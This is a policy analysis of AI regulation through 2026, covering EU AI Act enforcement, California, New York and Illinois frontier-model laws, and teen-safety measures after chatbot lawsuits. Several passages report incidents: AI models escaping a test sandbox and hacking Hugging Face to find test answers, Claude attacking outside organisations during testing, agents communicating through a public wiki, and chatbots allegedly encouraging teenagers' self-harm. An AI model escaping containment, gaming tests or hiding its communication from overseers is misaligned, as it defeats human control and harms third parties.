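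OpenAI, by contrast, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its first framework, from December 2023, but dropped it in April 2025. It still signed the final Code, which came out three months later. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI may assess manipulation in reports that only the AI Office sees, so a gap in a public framework does not prove that a company is breaking the rules. But because of these gaps, the public can follow the Code's effect at only two of the large labs.

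Nvidia is the counterexample, because it listed manipulation before the final Code existed and never signed the Code. Companies could read drafts before July 2025, so Nvidia may have taken the category from one of them, but it did not need to do so to comply with anything.

### Watermarks and labels

Watermarking AI-generated sound and images has gone from a promise companies made to the White House in 2023 to a legal duty. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited a study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, which found that companies had kept promises of this kind better than their other promises. The study probably overstates compliance, because it also gave the points to companies that generated no sound or images.

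Article 50 of the AI Act replaced the 2023 pledge with three obligations from 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Companies whose systems generate or alter content must put machine-readable marks in it so that software can detect its origin. This third obligation goes further than the pledge because it covers text as well as sound and images, and binds every company that offers such a system in Europe, including those that never made the pledge.

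Companies received extra time only to add machine-readable marks. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites the law firm Morgan Lewis on the deadlines. A system already on the European market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, while a system launched later needed them from its first day. Deepfake labels had no grace period, so a newspaper or advertiser that used an older image generator had to label its deepfakes in August even if the generator did not mark them until December.

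OpenAI had marking methods ready when the duty began. It attaches Content Credentials, a record of a file's origin that follows an industry standard called C2PA, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. By August it had extended these methods to audio, and it planned to extend them to text as standards mature. Text is harder to mark because a short passage leaves little room for a hidden signal and paraphrasing can remove it.

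Anthropic was further behind because the 2023 pledge had required little of it. The pledge did not cover text, and Claude produces text and, more recently, synthetic speech, but no images. The law is therefore the obvious reason Anthropic moved from following the technology to preparing for the legal deadlines.

OpenAI's case is less clear. It marked images before the law required it to, and had other reasons for doing so, including the 2023 pledge and public alarm about deepfakes. The law's main effect there was that OpenAI could no longer choose to stop. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have also signed a separate code on marking and labelling, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

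Enforcement of these rules will probably be uneven. The AI Office supervises products built by the same company that made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision, though the deadline was August 2025.

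### Enforcement since August 2026

Before the EU's powers over general-purpose AI models began, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

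The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received them, with one group of questions on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. Most requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. Labs that had taken part in these informal dialogues seem to have been treated more gently, at least at first, which gave companies a reason to cooperate before anyone could compel them.

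By then two of the most cooperative labs had become the main concern. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

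In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a different episode, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of it for weeks before confirming it publicly. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

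The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests in October (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had judged them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission later asked the two labs how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026) reports these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, along with an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity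 to check them.

Those answers may show which safeguards the labs added after the summer, but they won't easily show why, because a lab whose model has just attacked strangers has good reason to improve its containment even without a regulator.

The Commission had not punished anyone by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

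Any case will depend on whether the Act's exemption for research applies. Lawyers argue that it covers both breaches, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that reading, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. If the lawyers prevail, the Act will do little to regulate a model until a company puts it on the market, and safety before then will depend on the labs' own policies and on whatever other governments require.

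## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Most of the labs the EU supervises are based in California, where state law can apply to their work long before they sell a model in Europe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill that took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Lawmakers amended these bills in public, so outsiders can see which requirements were dropped and often who had objected.

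### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a cost of at least $100 million, and some models adapted from others. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have needed a "kill switch" to shut down a model and its copies completely. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check on customers who used it to train such models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that experts thought even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

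According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California should probably pass it. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical".

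Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so his objection can't fully explain the veto. The clearest difference between the two bills is how much they require of companies.

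After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured openness, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's new bill drew on it, but lawmakers cut the bill back considerably before passing it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to a September analysis by the California State Assembly. The July draft also required companies to report thefts of model weights that could create safety risks. A change on 5 September limited this duty to thefts that result in injury or death, as the San Francisco Public Press reported, although stolen weights could cause harm long after the theft. Lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

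CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents of SB 53. They argued for a national policy instead. Anthropic also preferred federal law but supported the bill because AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. Encode, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, so Newsom had probably decided before the vote what he would sign.

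### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Earlier versions would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. They would also have covered some cheaper models made by distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. CSIS found none of these provisions in the final text, which uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version while continuing to ask for a federal standard.

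Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, passed with broad support and requires independent outsiders to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
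|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Signed July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used them | Same as SB 53 | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
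| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The audits are the part of these laws most likely to change what labs do, since the audits that even Anthropic and OpenAI had promised mostly covered security. The Illinois law also binds the auditors, who must report a developer's violations and can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries this could deter the independent researchers who do much of the outside testing. Congress could also remove the audit requirement, since some federal proposals, including a bill Anthropic drafted in October 2026, would override state laws.

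### Why the lighter laws passed

CSIS compared nine sets of rules: the four state bills above, two more still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal for legislators that Anthropic published in 2025. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. CSIS concluded that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that match industry practice had become law.

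The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Only one of the six state bills, SB 1047, had failed outright. The other evidence is provisions that lawmakers removed from bills that passed, such as New York's ban on releasing high-risk models. Illinois is an exception because its law includes the annual audits that lawmakers in California and New York had removed.

The laws seem to resemble what companies were already doing both because lawmakers thought the labs' practices were sound and because the labs defeated other proposals. Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that every company would face the same rules. SB 53 and RAISE also both lost their requirements for outside evaluations amid industry opposition.

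CSIS prefers the term "coevolution". A small group of companies, academics and campaigners advised on most of these rules, so similar ideas appeared across them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on the Code and co-wrote the report Newsom commissioned. CSIS thinks SB 53 became the benchmark that other states' bills moved toward once it passed.

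### What a law adds to existing practice

The five largest labs had all published safety frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law isn't the reason those frameworks exist. But it could change what happens when a company ignores or abandons its framework.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework on catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must follow the framework, review it every year, update it within 30 days of a material change, and avoid misleading statements about its compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the full duties cover, that is 0.2% of revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its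 revenue.

Under SB 53, each company still writes its own framework and may rewrite it. The law doesn't require a general duty to pause, so Anthropic was able to drop that duty from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Such a law may even encourage vague frameworks, since a company is less likely to violate one that promises little. But releasing a model that exceeds the company's own limits, as xAI did in August 2025, would be riskier under the law.

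Outsiders would rarely know that a company had broken its framework. Transformer thought that getting caught would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up, which makes the whistleblower provisions more important than they look. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks or legal violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover legal fees, according to the National Law Review. Few customers would ask a supplier for these protections. Transformer also expected published frameworks to help people who sue the labs, because a court could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care.

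Large developers must now also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential, and the California Legislature exempted them and the incident reports from the state's public records law. Like the EU's AI Office, California may therefore learn things that the public does not.

Incident reporting had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, because it wanted to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected them to the outside world, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated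 actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. The reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

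The public's knowledge of the attack therefore comes mostly from Hugging Face, OpenAI and researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The two groups agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said it would have let the state begin mandatory audits. A legally required auditor would have had a stronger claim to see what OpenAI kept from METR and Redwood, though an annual audit might not have found the flaw in time. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Wiener still calls SB 53 a strong law, one he wrote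 so that Newsom would sign it. Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed both bills, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### One framework or two

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other rules, and kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy. Anthropic evidently considers itself covered by SB 53, which suggests that the law reaches further than CSIS thought. CSIS had concluded from public estimates of computing power that the law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI.

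California can punish Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework. It is much less clear that the state could punish the company for breaking the RSP, except perhaps where Anthropic had made misleading statements. Anthropic can therefore set ambitious goals in the RSP without risking a fine over every one, which is a legitimate reason to keep the two documents separate. But the more ambitious promises are also easier to withdraw, as Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP showed.

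The other large labs show less sign of this split. xAI replaced its August framework two days before SB 53 took effect, so it seems to have adapted its general policy to the law instead of writing a second one. Google likewise put its section on harmful manipulation in its main safety framework. Meta's framework is older than any of these laws. SB 53 gives Meta a reason to keep its framework up to date and follow it, but holds the company only to the promises it chooses to make there.

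A critic accused OpenAI of breaking the law in a dispute about the company's general safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defended itself by interpreting that document, which had begun as a voluntary policy but was now evidence in an argument about legal compliance.

### Alleged breaches and the state's response

The accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it was taking precautions against hackers who might misuse the model.

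The framework also called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines.

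OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model both posed a high cyber risk and had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown that ability in indirect tests, and the company's internal safety advisers agreed. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

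Calvin said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI's two decisions are also hard to reconcile. It took precautions against hackers because it could not rule out a danger, but it did not take the precautions against misbehaviour, even though it could not conclusively measure that danger either. This doesn't prove a violation, because OpenAI would have followed its framework if a court accepted the company's reading of it.

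The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It acted openly only after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

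California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims.

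Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. However, the statutes cited on its first page are older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may still play a part, because California's unfair competition law lets the state sue a business for violating other laws. SB 53's penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the older laws let Bonta ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

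## Protections for teenagers after lawsuits and a Senate hearing

Two years before California sued OpenAI, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Garcia alleged that its chatbots had sexually groomed him and encouraged him to kill himself. More families sued over the next year, and in autumn 2025 a federal regulator, the Senate and California's governor all acted on the issue. AI companies rarely face so many kinds of pressure at once, and voters could picture this harm more easily than the catastrophes that laws such as SB 53 address. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all tightened their rules for teenagers within eleven weeks.

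### Eleven weeks in 2025

Character.AI had already acted on the day Garcia sued, in October 2024, by introducing changes meant to keep minors out of sexual dialogues, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such changes take more than a day to build, so the company must have prepared them beforehand, perhaps because it knew the suit was coming.

On 14 August 2025, Horwitz (2025) revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, tested Meta AI and advised that nobody under 18 use it. According to Reuters (2025), Meta said the next day that it would train its chatbots to avoid flirting with minors or discussing suicide with them, and would temporarily limit minors' access to some characters.

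On 26 August Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their 16-year-old son, Adam, towards suicide. OpenAI promised parental controls the same day.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. The orders let the agency conduct broad studies without a specific enforcement case (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC wanted to know how the companies tested chatbots that act as companions, limited children's use of them and warned parents.

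Garcia, Matthew Raine and a third parent testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited Meta and other companies, but they declined. The same day, another family sued Character.AI over the suicide of a 13-year-old. Two days later, Hawley demanded documents from five companies. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October.

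The table lists the companies' measures and, in the second column, the time since the Raines' suit (OpenAI), Horwitz's report (Meta), or Garcia's suit (Character.AI).

| Measure | Time since the company's own trigger | FTC inquiry | Senate hearing | SB 243 signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises parental controls, 26 August 2025 | Same day | 16 days before | 21 days before | 48 days before |
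| Meta limits teenagers' chats, 29 August | 15 days | 13 days before | 18 days before | 45 days before |
| OpenAI describes its controls, 2 September | 7 days | 9 days before | 14 days before | 41 days before |
| OpenAI announces age prediction, 16 September | 21 days | 5 days after | Same day | 27 days before |
| OpenAI launches its controls, 29 September | 34 days | 18 days after | 13 days after | 14 days before |
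| Meta previews parental controls, 17 October | 64 days | 36 days after | 31 days after | 4 days after |
| Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, 29 October | About a year | 48 days after | 43 days after | 16 days after |
| Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters, 23 January 2026 | 162 days | 134 days after | 129 days after | 102 days after |

### What the companies had already planned

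OpenAI had probably started on its parental controls before the Raines sued. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it wrote that it had begun building features for families "earlier this year". Outsiders can't check this, but 34 days is a short time to design, build and test a system that links accounts and alerts parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The suit, or the publicity around it, more clearly affected when the company spoke publicly. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now.

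Some of the details do look like reactions. OpenAI's list of 2 September did not include blackout hours, when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) listed them as "a new control we're adding".

OpenAI made a bigger change to its policy on contacting the police. On 26 August it wrote that it did not refer cases of self-harm to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. On 16 September its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. OpenAI had defended the earlier policy on principle, and its reversal for minors 21 days later is hard to explain as part of an old plan. However, the company was still working out the procedure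 when the controls launched.

Age prediction, which estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, was a longer project. OpenAI could also use it to loosen its rules for adults, which is much safer when a chatbot maker knows which users are children. Altman's post argued that adults should get flirtatious conversation if they ask for it, and that autumn the company said it still intended to let adults generate erotic content.

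Character.AI seems to have planned less. It announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and that until then it would limit them to two hours a day at first and less later. It was still building the replacement, which would let teenagers make videos and stories with the characters, and had given itself 27 days to finish. The American Bazaar reports that the company said it was acting because of "questions that have been raised" about teenagers and chatbots, and MLex (2025) notes that its statement mentioned questions from regulators.

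Meta called its August limits temporary from the start. In October Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, promised that parents would be able to block AI characters, or switch them off altogether, from early 2026. In January Meta instead announced that it would remove the characters for all teenagers worldwide until it built a new version, and gave product development as the reason. YPulse, in *Meta is suspending teen’s access to AI characters* (2026), noted that Meta was about to face a trial in New Mexico over social media addiction and thought the timing was no coincidence. Both explanations may be true, since a company rebuilding a risky product has little reason to leave the old one running during a trial.

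### What California required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish details of the protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

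People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Lawmakers weakened this bill too. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, restricted features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. It also required every conversation to start with a notice that the chatbot was not human. The final law drops the restriction on rewards, even though the main complaint from Garcia and other parents was that companies built chatbots to keep children hooked.

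OpenAI was already doing much of what remained in SB 243. By August 2025 ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to hotlines and suggested breaks during very long sessions. Character.AI's ban went much further than the law, which lets minors go on chatting. SB 243 doesn't explain OpenAI's age prediction either. The law's special duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so a company that wanted to do the least would avoid learning users' ages.

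### Liability, law, parents and lost users

OpenAI had promised parental controls, and Meta had restricted its chatbots, before the FTC sent its orders and before the Senate hearing, so those events could have prompted the measures only if the companies expected them. The hearing probably influenced what OpenAI published on 16 September, because FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence* reports that the company announced its new safeguards just before the session began. But OpenAI had announced most of the parental controls two weeks earlier, and the new items were blackout hours, age prediction and contact with the authorities.

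Lawsuits fit the timing of OpenAI's changes best. Hawley told the hearing that companies would not change until they had to face juries, but OpenAI changed its plans three weeks after the Raines sued, so the prospect of a jury may be enough. Lawsuits explain Character.AI's timing less well. The company faced Garcia's suit for a year before it banned teenagers from open-ended chat. During that time, according to Jane Doe, the parent who testified anonymously, it tried to hold her to a contract that capped its liability at $100. The number of suits grew over that year and, as Garcia testified, the court had so far rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots. Losing that defence would have made every other suit more dangerous for the company. But the FTC inquiry, the hearing and SB 243 all came in the seven weeks before the ban, so the dates don't show which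 of these pressures led to it.

The dates also can't easily separate fear of lawsuits from fear of parents' anger, because a bereaved family's suit is itself a news story. Meta's case helps a little. The company acted 15 days after a news report, without waiting for a suit like the Raines', which suggests that embarrassment can be enough to produce a quick, limited change. But Meta already faced other litigation over young people, so legal risk may also have played a part.

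On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in its first post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that ChatGPT might eventually give an answer that goes against them "after many messages over a long period of time". This admission was relevant to the case, because Adam's parents said that ChatGPT had coached him for months. OpenAI may have expected the court documents to reveal the weakness anyway, but the admission fits better with an effort to keep the public's trust, or with real concern among its staff, than with legal caution.

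Ordinary customer demand for these protections is difficult to see because the people who want them are often not the people using the product. Bellan (2025) found in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that users had mixed reactions to the changes. Vaishnavi J (2025) treats protections for teenagers as a condition of being in the market in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*. She advises companies on youth safety, so she has an interest in that view.

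Companies also have a commercial reason to keep young users, which should push them towards weaker measures. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. By that figure, the ban affected a fairly small share of its users, although children often lie about their age. OpenAI and Meta, which have more to gain from keeping teenagers, kept them and added controls. Three companies are too few to prove the pattern, and Character.AI's ban may also reflect the allegations against it, which were among the worst.

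### Whether the protections lasted and worked

Both large companies added protections in 2026. In July, Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). OpenAI had launched similar alerts more than nine months earlier. In October, Meta extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Parents can see the topics their child has raised in the past week but not the conversations.

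Most of OpenAI's 2025 controls worked only if a parent and a teenager agreed to link their accounts. OpenAI fixed this weakness with the version described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), which has stricter defaults and applies to anyone ChatGPT estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's system cards also began to include tests of how its models treat minors, so outsiders can compare one model with the next.

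None of these announcements withdrew a protection, although companies have less reason to publicise a withdrawal than an addition. Meta always intended its pause on characters to be temporary. Character.AI's restrictions now depend on what happens to the company, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) and Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) describe both its lawsuits and its revenue problems. Character.AI and Google had agreed in January to settle families' suits. Losing teenage users may have hurt Character.AI's revenue, but neither article establishes that.

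Forty attorneys general have asked the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect children in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, since a buyer that paid for the user base might want the teenagers back. The states' notice is not yet an objection to any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

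There is less evidence on whether the protections work. In 2026 OpenAI reported that giving its default model summaries of earlier warning signs improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. This addresses the weakness it admitted in August 2025, but the figure comes from its own tests and does not measure how many teenagers still receive a harmful answer. For *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried and failed to reproduce Character.AI conversations from 2025 that Kentucky had cited in a lawsuit. One journalist's attempt is a weak test, because the worst conversations tend to develop over weeks.

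The ban may also have done some harm. A bioethicist at Berkeley warned that teenagers who had grown attached to a character might hurt themselves when it disappeared, and asked the state for a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI said it had reduced teenagers' hours gradually and offered mental health resources.

State officials were not satisfied. In August 2026 Meta reached an agreement with 51 attorneys general on protections for teenagers, which made part of its approach an obligation to governments. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, with many claims similar to those Meta had just settled. OpenAI had by then offered parental controls for more than a year.

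## Federal pressure on the labs under the Trump administration

While state officials were suing AI companies over inadequate protections for the public, the federal government mostly opposed new rules. In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and limiting federal AI funding in states with burdensome laws. That December, according to CSIS, Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also reportedly pressed Republican lawmakers in Utah to drop an AI safety bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*.

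The same administration still asked the labs for politically neutral chatbots, military AI without the developers' own limits on its use, early access to models that are good at hacking, and eventually records of safety incidents. Some of this pressure led companies to add safety measures, and some led them to drop them. The government was often also a customer, which makes the companies' motives harder to determine.

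### The order against "woke AI"

Trump made the first of these demands in an executive order he signed on 23 July 2025, hours after his administration released the Action Plan. He said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. One is truth-seeking, which includes prioritising historical accuracy. The other is ideological neutrality, which AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* summarises as a ban on developers intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output. The order left the details to the White House budget office and allowed exceptions for national security systems.

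Trump limited the order to federal purchasing and wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A lab that sold nothing to the government could therefore ignore the order. But a lab that sells to both the government and the public would rather train one model than two, so a purchasing rule can affect the models the public uses.

OpenAI published a test of political bias that October, and Anthropic published one in November. OpenAI asked its models roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and some in loaded language, and graded the replies for faults such as covering only one side or offering a political opinion as the model's own. Anthropic asked Claude to do the same political task from opposite sides, such as arguing for a policy and then against it, and checked whether it helped equally well. Anthropic released its test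 so that other developers could use it.

Both tests came out within four months of the order. Anthropic had a particular reason to care about federal buyers because it had announced an agreement in August 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches of the US government. The company later added political even-handedness to its public inventory, and Amodei cited its neutrality scores in reply to political criticism, including attacks by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser.

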